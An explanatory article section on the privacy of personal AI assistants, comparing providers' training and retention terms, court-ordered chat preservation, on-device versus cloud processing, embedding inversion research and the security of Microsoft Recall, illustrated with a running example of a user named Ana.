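OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta also treat personal and workplace accounts differently. The table gives their terms as of late 2025. All four revise these terms often, so anyone about to connect a mailbox should check the current version.

| Company | Personal accounts | Workplace accounts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | May train on chats and on data from connected apps while "Improve the model for everyone" is on; normally erases deleted chats within 30 days; users delete saved memories separately | No training by default |
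| Anthropic (Claude) | Trains on chats if the user allows it, and then keeps them for up to five years instead of 30 days; leaves out raw content from connectors unless the user copies it into the chat | No training under its commercial terms |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Trains on chats in many countries unless the user opts out; saves chats for 18 months by default | Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search an organization's mail, calendars and files, does not use prompts, answers or retrieved data to train foundation models |
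| Meta (Meta AI) | Since December 16, 2025, uses conversations with its AI to select posts and ads in most countries, with no way to opt out except not using it | The announcement of this change dealt with Meta's consumer apps |

Workplace customers get the better terms largely because they sign contracts and can switch providers. Those terms give employees some protection from the model provider, but their employer may be able to read what they ask. Of the consumer terms, Anthropic's rule for connectors protects email the most. As with Google's rule, however, if Claude summarizes an email in its answer, the summary is presumably part of the chat, even though the raw email is not.

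### A court order to keep deleted chats

A court can also order a company to keep data that it promised to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles to train models. On May 13, 2025, the magistrate judge in the case, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The news organizations suing OpenAI feared losing evidence, because people who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might delete those chats.

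The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and developers who sent requests through OpenAI's programming interface. It excluded the Enterprise and Edu plans and developers whose agreements barred OpenAI from storing their requests. When users covered by the order deleted a chat, it disappeared from their view, but OpenAI kept a copy. At least one ChatGPT user asked to intervene on privacy grounds, and Wang refused. OpenAI also objected to the order, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld it on June 26.

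On October 9, 2025, Wang approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted data as of September 26. OpenAI resumed its usual practice of deleting data within 30 days, but it still had to keep the data it had already set aside, which it described as limited user data from April to September 2025. It stored this data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access.

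Disclosing chats to the Times required a separate order from the one to preserve the logs. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024, so it did not come from the deleted chats that OpenAI had set aside in 2025. The plaintiffs' lawyers and experts could now study what people with no part in the lawsuit had typed.

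If Ana had asked ChatGPT about her pharmacy receipt in June 2025 and deleted the chat that evening, following all of OpenAI's instructions, the company would still have had to keep the answer. It would have had nothing to preserve if it had never stored the chat.

### How modest is the risk?

Most people arguably have little to fear from a provider seeing their data. They choose to connect their apps, and they can disconnect them and delete their history. Companies that break their published promises risk lawsuits and regulatory action. Large providers employ full-time security teams, which few individuals could match. Human reviewers read only a subset of chats, and contractors receive them without the account attached. If someone's connected email is used only to recommend a restaurant and perhaps show a hotel advertisement, the harm may be close to nothing.

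All of this depends on the terms in force on a given day. Google launched Personal Intelligence in January 2026 (Nolan, 2026) and opened it to all US users in March. Anyone who connected Gmail to Search before October 16 did so while the privacy policy still ruled out ads based on Gmail content. The new exception applies to people who "choose" to make their data available, and their earlier decision to connect Gmail counts as that choice, even though they made it to get better search results. Google changed the use of the data, which is the parameter Datta wanted to add to Nissenbaum's five.

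Google had given some warning of the change, but most people who tapped "connect" in a pop-up would not have seen it coming unless they followed the trade press closely. In March, Google announced that users with Personal Intelligence would see no ads in AI Mode for now, but that it expected ads to work similarly for them later, according to TechSpot's *Google's privacy policy now has a loophole* (2026). When a reporter then asked whether the company used the feature to target ads elsewhere, such as in regular searches, a spokesperson replied, "That's not the case today," according to Fast Company Middle East's *Google promised not to show ads based on your emails*. Lena Cohen, a technologist at EFF, objected in the same article that users shouldn't need a journalist to find this out.

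Google is not unusual. Until 2025, Anthropic did not train on ordinary consumer chats by default. In August 2025, it gave existing users until early October to decide whether to allow it, in a notice with the switch already set to "on". The new terms applied to new chats and to old ones that users resumed. Meta's change in December 2025 offered no such choice. Anthropic's method was the fairest of the three because it asked each user, although the default favoured the company.

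Deletion is the best defence against later changes, but users have to know where to delete their data. Shah (2026), in *Don't want Google using your Gmail or Photos info for ads?*, found that when people disconnect the apps, Google warns them that it can still use data it has already collected, including for ads. To prevent that, they also have to delete their Search Services History on a separate page. Sood (2026), in *Google makes a privacy policy exception*, notes that the saved data may remain even after the original email is gone.

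A rough calculation shows how much the length of storage matters. Suppose that in any year there is a constant chance, at rate *λ*, of an event that exposes stored chats to someone new, such as a breach, a court order or a change of terms. A chat that the company keeps for *T* years then has this probability of exposure:

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda T}$$

If *λ* is 0.02 a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the probability is about 0.016% for a chat kept for 72 hours, 3% for one kept for 18 months and 9.5% for one kept for five years. The real rate is unknown and surely differs between companies. But while the probability is small, it grows almost in proportion to time, so it is roughly 180 times as high for 18 months as for 72 hours, whatever the exact rate.

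There is therefore a fairly strong case that the risk is modest for someone who uses the short retention settings, leaves training off and has little in their mailbox that a court, an employer or a former partner would want. The case is weaker for someone like Ana, who might connect her accounts for one dinner and leave them connected for years. Her provider may never do anything she objects to, but she would be relying on its current terms and any that replace them.

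## What on-device processing protects

On-device processing runs the language model on the user's own phone or computer, so the request does not go to a server. If the model provider never receives the request, the user doesn't have to trust the provider's current or future terms to protect it.

The term "on-device processing" describes only where the model runs. A phone can also store records, search them or keep an assistant's memory, and a product may do only some of these locally. Ana's phone holds a copy of her mail, but a cloud assistant could upload parts of it when she asks a question. A phone with a local index can search the mail itself but may then send the results to a cloud model. An assistant could also keep its memory on the phone and still attach it to each cloud request.

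Data can also leave a phone that processes speech itself. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, terms from February 2026 that predate Siri AI, describes devices that process the user's speech without sending the audio to Apple. Apple could still keep transcripts of Siri requests for up to two years and review some of them. It filed the transcripts under a random identifier that changed several times an hour, not under the user's account.

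A request is fully local only if the phone itself searches the records, assembles the context, runs the model and saves any memory, and uploads nothing about the request afterwards.

### What the provider no longer receives

Processing a request on the device removes every risk of exposing its content at the provider, although software or people can reintroduce some of these risks.

| Event at the provider | Why a fully local request rules it out | What could bring it back |
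|---|---|---|
| Processing in memory | Only the phone's memory holds the readable context | Fallback to a cloud model |
| Logging | No request reaches the servers that write the logs | Usage statistics or crash reports that include text |
| Retention | The provider has no chat to keep | A synced chat history that the provider can read |
| Human review | Reviewers have nothing to open | A user who attaches the chat to feedback |
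| Training | The phone downloads the model's parameters and sends no text back | Software that trains the model on the phone and uploads the adjustments |
| Advertising use | The provider's ad system receives no text to derive interests from | An app that works out interests on the phone and uploads them |
| Legal disclosure | The provider has nothing to hand over | A demand for the phone itself, or for an app host's copy |
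| Theft or insider access | A break-in at the provider exposes nothing from the request | A break-in on the phone |

Ana still has to trust whoever writes the software, since an update could make the assistant upload what it used to keep on the phone. EFF's test of turning off the internet connection doesn't remove the need for that trust, because an app could save the request and upload it when the connection returns.

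### Ana's request on her phone

Suppose Ana's phone has a model with 4 billion parameters, and she turns off the internet before asking for the dinner. The phone computes an embedding of her request and compares it with the index of her mail, calendar and chats. The search returns about 3,000 tokens: two weeks of calendar entries, some restaurant receipts, the pharmacy receipt and a few messages.

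The model reads this context in the phone's memory. It rules out Thursday because Ben has therapy, picks Friday, and suggests a trattoria from her receipts instead of a wine bar. It drafts an invitation, and the assistant saves "Ana does not drink wine" on the phone. When Ana reconnects and sends the invitation, the chat company carries an encrypted message, just as if she had typed it herself.

Only software on Ana's phone has read the assembled context, so the model provider's estimated probability that she is pregnant stays at 2% instead of rising to 83%. The mail and calendar companies still have one clue each. Ben's message about therapy doesn't reach the model provider either.

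Running the model on the phone may make the plan worse. The model can't check whether the trattoria is still open, because it has no information from after its training. A web search would fix that, but it would send a query off the phone.

### Why requests still go to the cloud

Fresh information is one reason to contact a server. A more basic one is memory. A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training, and a standard model uses all of them for every token it writes, so the phone has to keep them in working memory. With *N* parameters of *b* bits each, they take

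$$M_{\text{parameters}} = \frac{N \times b}{8}\ \text{bytes}$$

A model with 4 billion parameters takes up 2 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter, and one with 400 billion takes up 200 GB. Apple's AI features need a device with at least 8 GB of memory, according to Tom's Guide's *Siri AI may be privacy-first* (2026), and the operating system and other apps use part of that. The smaller model fits on an 8 GB phone, but the larger one needs 25 times the phone's total memory.

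A phone can run a model larger than its memory by keeping most of the model in flash storage, where it also keeps photos and apps. Apple's most powerful on-device model works this way, using only 1 to 4 billion of its 20 billion parameters at a time. At 4 bits each, the full model would take 10 GB of storage and the active part at most 2 GB of memory. Flash is too slow to swap parameters for every token, so the software chooses a set for each prompt and revises it only periodically. *Paging the Experts* (2026), which describes another system for running a large model from an iPhone's flash storage, treats total size, computation and data movement as separate limits. A model that needs little computation can therefore still be slow, because the phone has to wait for parameters to arrive from storage.

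The context needs memory too. As a model reads, it stores a "key" and a "value" for each token in each of its layers, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new word. Take a model with 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (parts that work in parallel). If each head stores lists of 128 numbers at 2 bytes per number, then one token takes

$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072\ \text{bytes} = 128\ \text{KiB}$$

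The first 2 is for the key and the value. At that rate, the 3,000 tokens for Ana's dinner take about 0.4 GB. A context of 32,000 tokens takes about 4.2 GB, more than twice as much as the 4-billion model's parameters. Together they would fill 6.2 GB of an 8 GB phone's memory.

An inbox is usually far longer than 32,000 tokens, which hold only 80 emails if the average email has 400 tokens. Ten thousand emails would come to 4 million tokens, and their keys and values would need about 524 GB of memory. Some models store the keys and values in fewer bits or limit most layers to recent text, but even a quarter of that total would not fit in a phone's memory.

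A local search index avoids most of this. If the phone stores one embedding of 384 numbers for each email, at 2 bytes per number, the index for all 10,000 emails takes under 8 MB. The phone can search it quickly and give the model only the ten best matches, which need about half a gigabyte of memory. This works well when a few messages contain the answer, but badly for a question such as how much Ana has spent on eating out in five years, because the assistant would have to read hundreds of receipts in batches and add up the results.

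Reading long inputs also takes time and power. *Personal AI, On Personal Devices* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2026) timed models on requests with 32,000 tokens of input. On a Mac Mini with an M4 chip, a model with 9 billion parameters took 90 seconds to read the input, and one with about 4 billion took 40 seconds. A workstation graphics card that costs $8,900 read the same amount in a quarter of a second with a larger model. On the Mac, the 9-billion-parameter model used about 7.5 watt-hours to read the input and write a long answer, roughly half of what a typical phone battery holds.

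### How well local models do an assistant's work

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also measured how much quality users lose with a local model. In two existing assistants, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, they replaced the cloud model Claude Opus 4.6 with Qwen3.5-9B, an open model that a good laptop can run. Accuracy fell by 25 to 39 percentage points. Much of the loss came from the surrounding software, because the developers had written its prompts, tool descriptions and settings for a cloud model. When the researchers used their own system, OpenJarvis, to rebuild that software around the same small model, the loss shrank to between 6 and 17 points.

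OpenJarvis compared models across eight benchmarks with 508 tasks, including office work, customer service, coding and research. To try to tune the smaller models, it used a cloud model to analyze the local assistant's failures and propose changes to its prompts, tools, settings or parameters. It kept a change only if it improved performance on held-out tasks without noticeably reducing it elsewhere.

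| Model | Hardware it suits | Average accuracy | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Cloud servers | 83.5% | Not tuned |
| Qwen3.5-122B | A workstation with 128 GB of memory | 80.3% | Not tuned |
| Qwen3.5-9B | A desktop or good laptop | 67.4% | 82.3% |
| Gemma4-E4B | A small laptop or recent phone | 50.1% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | A small laptop or recent phone | 34.8% | 57.6% |

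The headline gap of only 3.2 points between local and cloud is for the 122-billion-parameter model, which takes about 122 GB at the 8 bits per parameter that the researchers used. The cheapest machine they list for it costs $3,499. Phone-sized models trailed the cloud by 33 to 49 points before tuning and 20 to 26 after it. A phone may do worse still, because the researchers ran the two smallest models at 16 bits per parameter, which takes 8 GB instead of 2. They also tuned separately for each benchmark and reported the best result from three cloud "teacher" models, so someone with a mixture of tasks should expect worse results.

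Performance varies widely by task, which the average doesn't show. On PinchBench, whose 23 tasks include calendar and email work, Qwen3.5-9B scored 96.8% without tuning and Claude scored 100%. On GAIA, which requires web searches and several steps of reasoning, Qwen scored 35% and Claude 62%. Planning a dinner is closer to the PinchBench tasks, though 23 tasks is a small sample.

Tuning creates its own privacy risk because the cloud teacher reads records of the assistant's work. OpenJarvis can use artificial examples instead of the user's own, and it removes identifying details from any user records before sending them. Once tuned, the model runs locally, but the assistant may still send queries to a web search service or fetch mail through a connector.

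This May 2026 comparison is the most recent broad one, and both kinds of model have improved since. Saad-Falcon and colleagues estimate that open models trail the best cloud models by 6 to 12 months on personal-assistant tasks. If that gap holds, a fixed task like Ana's dinner should need the cloud less and less, while the newest and hardest tasks will still be sent there.

### Where each part of Siri AI runs

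Siri AI searches the user's content on the device, but its models run either on the device or on Apple's private cloud servers. *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) describes a layer called the System Orchestrator that coordinates three sources: the Semantic Index of the user's content, whatever is on the screen, and an App Toolbox for acting inside apps. The index finds items by meaning, and the toolbox identifies app functions that might help with a request, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27*. Apple states that the index and the toolbox "work entirely on device" but does not promise this for the models.

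For Ana's dinner, her iPhone would search her mail, calendar and messages without contacting a server. It could search another company's chat app only if the developer had connected that app to Spotlight, Apple's search system. The phone would then select a model to process the results. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* says the software "analyzes whether [a request] can be processed on device", but gives no rule Ana could use to predict the outcome.

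In Apple's examples, an on-device model selects priority notifications, while a request to generate an image goes to a server. Apple uses its largest server model for "agentic tool use and complex reasoning". Arranging a dinner across a calendar, a mailbox and a group chat is agentic tool use, so Ana's request could well leave the phone. The local index would still have kept thousands of irrelevant emails on the phone. But the clinic visits, the receipt and the message about wine could all go to the server, because the search had selected them as relevant. Her protection would then depend on how well the server prevents its operator from reading the data.

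Ana can find out about the fallback afterwards by going to the privacy settings and exporting a report of requests that her phone sent to the private cloud. The report covers the last 15 minutes by default, or seven days if she changes the setting, and she has to open the data file in a text reader. Apple may also collect the approximate size of a request, the features it used and how long it took, without linking them to her account.

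Apple's iWork and Freeform apps ask for permission before sending data to Google Cloud, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google*, which does not report a similar request for Siri. Without a visible signal, people can easily misunderstand where their data is processed. For example, Tom's Guide wrote that Apple had built Siri AI to run "without ever sending your data to a server in the cloud", but the same article describes the servers it uses a few paragraphs later.

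### Gemini Nano on Android

Gemini Nano is Google's counterpart to Apple's on-device models. The ordinary Gemini app uses a different model and sends most requests to Google's servers. Android apps use Gemini Nano through AICore, a system service that downloads, updates and runs the model. According to Google's developer documentation, AICore has no direct internet access and keeps no record of a request or its answer after processing. Saad-Falcon and colleagues class both Gemini Nano and Apple's models as closed systems that run only on their makers' software, so users can't substitute a model or tune one as OpenJarvis does.

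AICore protects only the step it performs. The app that calls it chooses the text, receives the answer and can upload either. The app also checks whether Gemini Nano is available on the phone. If it isn't, the developer can leave the feature out or send the request to a cloud model. Whether Android users get a clear warning that their text is going to the cloud may therefore depend on the app.

On Google's Pixel phones, Gemini Nano helps run Magic Cue, which offers personal information before the user asks for it. When the Tom's Guide reviewer phoned a vet, Magic Cue displayed the date of his dog's next appointment, which he had been meaning to ask about. He later turned the feature off, mostly because it felt "supremely creepy", and he felt the same unease about Siri AI despite believing Apple's privacy claims. Keeping data from a provider does not address this unease, which resembles the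 discomfort Monteiro and colleagues' participants felt at surprising inferences.

### People who already use local models

People who have a local model do not necessarily use it for sensitive matters. In *AI is from the devil*, Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues (2025) surveyed 422 people. Of these, 138 used only cloud assistants, 41 used only local ones, 122 used both and 121 used neither. About half of the local users gave privacy as a reason for running a model themselves, but slightly more gave availability. Across 21 countries, local use was more common where internet connections were slower (correlation −0.62).

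People who used both local and cloud assistants told cloud assistants more than cloud-only users did. About 80% had shared something about their mental health with a cloud assistant, compared with 46% of cloud-only users. They also used cloud assistants more often, with over 70% using them at least daily compared with about 42%, so they may be enthusiasts who use every kind of assistant for everything. The survey suggests that people with a local model don't automatically keep their secrets on it, though it doesn't show that owning one makes them less careful.

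Three quarters of non-users were at least moderately worried about a cloud service having data on their physical health, compared with fewer than half of users. But of the 103 non-users who gave reasons for not using an assistant, 65% said they had no need or opportunity, and only about 10% mentioned a lack of trust. A more private assistant might reassure many of these people without giving them a reason to start using one.

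These findings are all self-reported, and Zufferey and colleagues did not ask which local software people used. In a screening survey of 1,993 people, 36% of cloud users said they also ran a local model, which seems high given that doing so then took some technical effort. Some may have counted a cloud assistant's phone app as local, which would make the comparison between the groups less reliable.

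Zufferey and colleagues suggest a private mode that, when turned on, processes data only on the device. It would let Ana decide whether the phone can fall back to the cloud before it sends anything, instead of reading about it in a report afterward. She could turn the mode on to plan the dinner, accepting a clumsier plan or a refusal, then turn it off to ask a cloud model about the World Cup schedule.

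## What stays exposed on the device itself

If Ana plans her dinner with the internet off, no company receives the request, but her phone still holds the index of her mail, calendar and chats, the finished plan, and the note that she doesn't drink wine. In *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, Chung and Badhe (2026) argue that where the computing happens doesn't settle whether a use of the data is justified. They list six ways a local assistant can fail its user, which they call privacy-failure surfaces.

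| Surface | What happens | An example on Ana's phone |
|---|---|---|
| Access expansion | An app or assistant reaches data that its task gives it no authority to use | A restaurant app that can't open her mail learns about her receipts by asking the assistant |
| Context collapse | Information from one part of life shapes another | Her clinic visits influence the wording of an invitation to friends |
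| Inference amplification | The assistant creates a sensitive fact that no source states | It concludes that she is pregnant |
| Persistence and secondary use | Data outlives the task it served | It keeps that conclusion and applies it when she asks about a job offer |
| Actionable disclosure | An action carries information that it shouldn't | The booking tells the restaurant that a guest is pregnant |
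| Governance drift | The system's reach changes after someone has checked it | An update adds her photos to the index |

The first four can happen while the phone is offline. Ana may not mind them while only she uses the phone, so how much they matter depends largely on who else can get into it.

### What the companies' documents establish

Chung and Badhe built an audit around these surfaces and applied it to four systems. Two of them, Apple's Foundation Models and Android's AICore, let apps use a model on the device. The third is Apple's private cloud, Private Cloud Compute. The fourth, Microsoft's Recall, saves pictures of a Windows user's screen so the user can search them later. The audit rated each system from 0 to 3 on five dimensions, using 24 public sources and no tests on devices.

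All four systems scored 1 both for limiting data to what a task needs and for keeping areas of life apart and restraining inferences. Each restricts who can access the data, but the documents describe no limits that depend on the task. For example, Recall's users can exclude an app or a website, but the same exclusions apply to every search.

On memory and deletion, Foundation Models scored 1, while AICore, Private Cloud Compute and Recall each scored 2. AICore and Private Cloud Compute are specified not to keep requests, whereas Recall keeps a great deal and Microsoft documents what it keeps. On accountability, Private Cloud Compute and Recall scored 1, and the evidence was too thin to score AICore and Foundation Models.

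All four systems scored "undetermined" on the remaining dimension, control over tools and fallback, which includes whether the user is notified of them. A score of 0 would have required evidence that a control was missing, and the documents didn't supply that either. For each system, they left unclear at least one notice that the system itself should give. A full specification would name the event that triggers the notice, who sees it, where the data goes and what it contains. For Private Cloud Compute, the gap was notice that a request is leaving the device. Ana can export a report afterwards, but it can't warn her beforehand. For Recall, the gap was notice of its occasional internet requests for website icons and similar details.

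No system could have scored 3, because that score requires test results. A low score may therefore reflect thin documentation rather than weak protection. A colleague of Chung and Badhe rated the systems separately and matched their ratings on 19 of 20 items. This agreement is weaker evidence of reliability than the figure suggests, because three of the five dimensions had the same result for every system and the colleague worked from a guide that an author had prepared.

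Chung, Badhe and the colleague all work at Google, which makes AICore. The only disagreement was over AICore's accountability, which one author scored 1 and the colleague left undetermined. The published table uses the colleague's stricter rating. The audit leaves out Google's private cloud system. It works better as a list of questions to ask these companies than as a ranking of their products, and Chung and Badhe say it is not a ranking.

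### Why an index is not anonymous

An index of embeddings contains lists of numbers and no readable sentences, so it is tempting to treat it as harmless. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that it isn't. Given an embedding *e* and the model *φ* that produced it, they looked for the text whose own embedding comes closest:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x}\ \cos\big(\phi(x),\,e\big)$$

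Nobody can try every possible text, so Morris and colleagues trained one model to guess the text from its embedding and a second to correct the guess. In each round, they computed the guess's embedding, and the second model revised the text to bring its embedding closer to the original. After 50 rounds, with several candidates considered in each, they had recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages word for word. They also recovered 89% of the full names in clinical notes of the same length, into which other researchers had inserted invented names.

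Longer texts were much harder to recover. With an OpenAI embedding model and passages averaging 81 tokens, the attack recovered only 8% of passages exactly, though it still recovered most of the individual words. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) replicated the main results, confirmed that the method is sensitive to text length, and recovered some passwords. In its tests, storing the embedding's numbers less precisely made the attack less effective while keeping search usable.

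The attack works on newer embedding models too. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained it against a more recent OpenAI model and used only five rounds of correction. They recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions of 60 to 80 characters and 24.5% of general ones, ignoring differences in case and spacing. The health-related instructions are not medical records, and they may have been easier to recover because they often share stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), some later methods need few or no leaked examples from the system under attack, provided the attacker can run that system's embedding model.

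One proposed defence is to add random noise to every embedding. In Morris and colleagues' test, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 made search only about 2% worse and cut the score for recovered text to 13% of its former level. But an attacker can train a model to remove the noise before reconstructing the text. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) did this in *Denoising-Aware Inversion* and scored about two and a half times as high as the older attack, which had done badly on noisy embeddings.

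Ana's "no wine for me" is short enough to be easy to recover from its embedding. A 400-token email is about three times as long as the longest passages Morris and colleagues tried, so an attacker would be more likely to recover names and fragments than the whole message. The attacker also needs the embedding model, but a phone that indexes its own data has to store that model.

Someone who can copy the index can often copy the messages too, and then has no need to reconstruct them. Embeddings add the most risk when they remain after the text is deleted. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 records from a common database for embeddings and found all 500 embeddings still in its files, because the software had only marked them as deleted. They recovered about a quarter of the names and 46% of the places from the deleted embeddings of 98 biographies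 of living people. They recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes full of doctors' shorthand, which their model had not learned to reconstruct.

The researchers propose encrypting the embeddings and destroying the key when the data is deleted. They tested databases that developers use, not the indexes on Apple's or Google's phones, which may erase data properly. If Ana's phone doesn't erase data properly, deleting the pharmacy receipt would leave a version of it behind. Assistant memory is easier to read than any embedding because it is stored as plain sentences.

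### Microsoft Recall

Microsoft's Recall has had more public scrutiny than any other local index. It takes a snapshot of the screen every so often when the content has changed, extracts the text, and builds an index that the user can search by describing what they remember. None of this processing requires the cloud. Recall also stores details such as window titles and how long each app was in use. On a computer with 512 GB of storage, Windows sets aside 75 GB for snapshots by default and deletes the oldest ones when that space runs out.

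The first version of Microsoft's Recall stored screenshots and activity logs in unencrypted files, although Microsoft had announced it in 2024 as a private feature because it was local (Tech Newsday, *Microsoft's Recall feature raises new security concerns despite overhaul*). The security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that malware that used to steal saved passwords could now take three months of what someone had typed and viewed from one database. Microsoft postponed the release.

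Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes the redesign of Recall, which is now off unless the user turns it on. Recall encrypts the snapshots and the index, and a security chip protects the keys. After the user signs in with a face or fingerprint, Recall decrypts the data inside an enclave, a region of memory that even the computer's administrator can't read. A filter is meant to leave out passwords, identity numbers and card numbers. Microsoft encrypts the embeddings too, because they "may reference private information". It also wrote that expiring sign-ins would restrict malware trying to "ride along" with the user.

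The new version reached most compatible computers in May 2025. Kaspersky's *Should you disable Microsoft Recall in 2025?* judged its security "significantly enhanced" but questioned whether the convenience was worth the risk. Some apps blocked Recall from capturing their windows anyway, including the messaging app Signal (Schneier, 2025, in *Crypto-Gram*) and the Brave browser (Risky Bulletin). Proton, which sells privacy software, objected that Recall can also record people who never agreed to it. If Ana used Recall and read the group chat on her laptop in an app that doesn't block it, Ben's message about therapy could end up in her snapshots.

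In 2026 the security researcher Alexander Hagenah released TotalRecall Reloaded, a tool that extracts data from Recall. It runs without administrator rights and waits for the user to open Recall and sign in, Windows Central reports. The enclave then decrypts the snapshots and passes them to an ordinary program for display, and the tool reads them from that program. It can keep reading them long after the user has stopped using Recall. Even without a sign-in, it can fetch the latest snapshot and some details about the database, or delete the database.

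Hagenah called the enclave "rock solid" and said the weakness lies in what happens to data after decryption. PC Gamer quotes him as saying, "The vault door is titanium. The wall next to it is drywall." Microsoft replied that he had found no vulnerability. Thurrott's *Microsoft Denies a New Recall Security Vulnerability Claim* agrees with Microsoft, because a program that someone runs on Windows can generally access whatever that person can. Neowin's *Windows 11's controversial Recall is under fire again, while Microsoft denies flaws* counters that the redesign was supposed to prevent such access.

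Both sides describe the same behaviour, and Thurrott is right that it is normal for Windows. But Recall gathers a person's history in advance, while malware on most computers has to collect it from many places, and much of what appears on a screen is never saved to a file. The redesign protects against someone who removes the disk from a stolen laptop or has a separate account on the same computer, but much less against malware running in the user's own account.

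Microsoft is working on per-app permissions for all Windows 11 software, according to TechRadar's *'Huge changes are coming to Windows 11 privacy'*. These might eventually narrow that gap. Microsoft is also testing Project Pantheon, a memory app that saves only what the user selects (Huculak, 2026, *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*). WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026) calls Pantheon a cloud program, so its users would apparently record less about themselves but send what they record to a server. ChatGPT's Mac app now offers a similar feature called Computer History, according to Windows Central's *Mac users can now let ChatGPT remember their computer activity*.

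### Who can reach the index

The person most likely to look through Ana's phone is someone she lives with. A partner who knows her passcode could always read her mail, but to work out why she stopped drinking, they would have had to open three apps and connect the clues. With an assistant, the partner can ask that question directly, and the software finds and combines the clues. Chung and Badhe list abuse survivors among the people most exposed to this. A second sign-in helps only if the partner can't pass it. Recall requires a face or fingerprint at setup, but afterwards it accepts a PIN as a fallback so that a broken sensor doesn't lock the owner out, and a partner may well know the PIN.

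An employer has a different kind of access because it manages the device. Microsoft removes Recall from managed computers by default. If the employer allows Recall, administrators can set how long snapshots last and which apps to exclude, but they can't view the snapshots or start saving them without the employee's consent. This design is fairly strong, but it covers only Recall, and an employer can install other monitoring software on a computer it owns. Chung and Badhe warn that workers may also leave traces in administrators' logs and in tools that check for leaks of company data.

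Malware doesn't need the passcode or the employer's authority. It can wait, as Hagenah's tool does, until Ana unlocks everything herself. This is harder on her phone than on her laptop, because phones generally isolate apps from one another more strictly than Windows does.

A repair shop often keeps the device for days. If the phone is locked and its storage encrypted, the repairer can replace the screen without being able to read the stored data. The risk comes from giving the shop the passcode to test the repair, because the repairer then has the same access a partner would have. Backups can contain older copies of the index, including records that Ana has since deleted from the phone.

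Police with a warrant can demand data from a company, but when the data is only on the phone, they need the phone and a way to unlock it. American courts disagree about whether a suspect has to reveal a passcode. Ana would usually know that the police had taken her phone, whereas a company may hand over her records without telling her at the time. Seizing phones is also slower than ordering one company to produce 20 million chats. But a search of an unlocked phone can turn up the index, the memory and the end-to-end encrypted chats together. Chung and Badhe single out journalists, clinicians and lawyers as people who may face this kind of compelled access, which would also expose their sources, patients and clients.

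### When a cloud account is safer

A well-run data centre has guards, encrypted disks, engineers who install security fixes promptly and logs of who opened what. Ana's old laptop may have an unencrypted disk, a password on a sticky note and two years of missed updates. The data centre looks like the better place to keep an index of her personal data.

Whether it is depends on how often a break-in on the laptop also opens the cloud account. Let *p*<sub>d</sub> be the chance that someone breaks into the device in a given year, *p*<sub>c</sub> the chance of a break-in at the provider, and *f* the share of device break-ins that also expose what is in the cloud. The chance of exposure is *p*<sub>d</sub> for a local index and, if the probabilities are small, about *p*<sub>c</sub> + *f p*<sub>d</sub> for a cloud one. The cloud is therefore safer when

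$$p_c < (1-f)\,p_d$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the neglected laptop has a 5% chance of a break-in and the provider 0.5%. If 30% of laptop break-ins also open the account, the cloud index has a 2% chance of exposure (0.5% plus 30% of 5%), well below the laptop's 5%. If 95% do, the figure is 5.25%, slightly worse than the laptop's. For a well-kept laptop with a 0.5% chance of a break-in, the cloud can't be safer, because the provider's own risk already equals the laptop's.

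If Ana's laptop is stolen, her data is safer in the cloud than on an unencrypted disk. A thief can read the disk, but Ana can sign the laptop out of her cloud account from another device. The cloud's advantage is much smaller against malware. Risky Bulletin describes malware that steals login cookies, the small files that keep a browser signed in. An attacker with one of these cookies can often open the cloud account without a password. Moving the assistant to the cloud also doesn't protect mail and messages already stored on the laptop.

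The formula covers only break-ins, so it leaves out what the provider may do with the data under its terms. It also treats each person separately, although one break-in at a provider can expose millions of people, which attracts more capable attackers. Still, someone who won't install updates or encrypt a disk has reason to prefer a careful provider, but for most people it would be easier to turn on automatic updates and disk encryption.

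### Trust in the next update

Automatic updates leave Ana dependent on the company that sends them. Chung and Badhe treat the maker of the operating system as "semi-trusted". They assume it won't deliberately steal users' data, since a malicious maker could read every file, ship a hostile update and forge the evidence shown to the user. No setting in the assistant would protect against that. Ana already takes this risk whenever she reads mail on her phone, so a local assistant adds no new company for her to trust.

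It does give that company's ordinary decisions more effect. An update could widen what the index covers, lengthen how long the assistant remembers, or start sending a server requests that used to stay on the phone. Each change might be well meant and might make the assistant better for Ana. Recall already has some ways for data to leave the computer. Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience* says snapshots stay on the computer, but filing feedback sends data to Microsoft, including any screenshots the user attaches. In the European Economic Area, users can export their snapshots to other companies' apps, once or continuously. Microsoft promises that any future option to share data will require the user's explicit and informed action.

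Updates also repair security holes that malware uses, so refusing them is not a solution. Chung and Badhe instead propose checking each update. An auditor would plant a distinctive word in mail that a task shouldn't access, run the same requests before and after the update, and look for the word in the answers, the memory and the outgoing traffic. The auditor would also list every new destination for data and check whether users were notified of it. Chung and Badhe have not run these tests.

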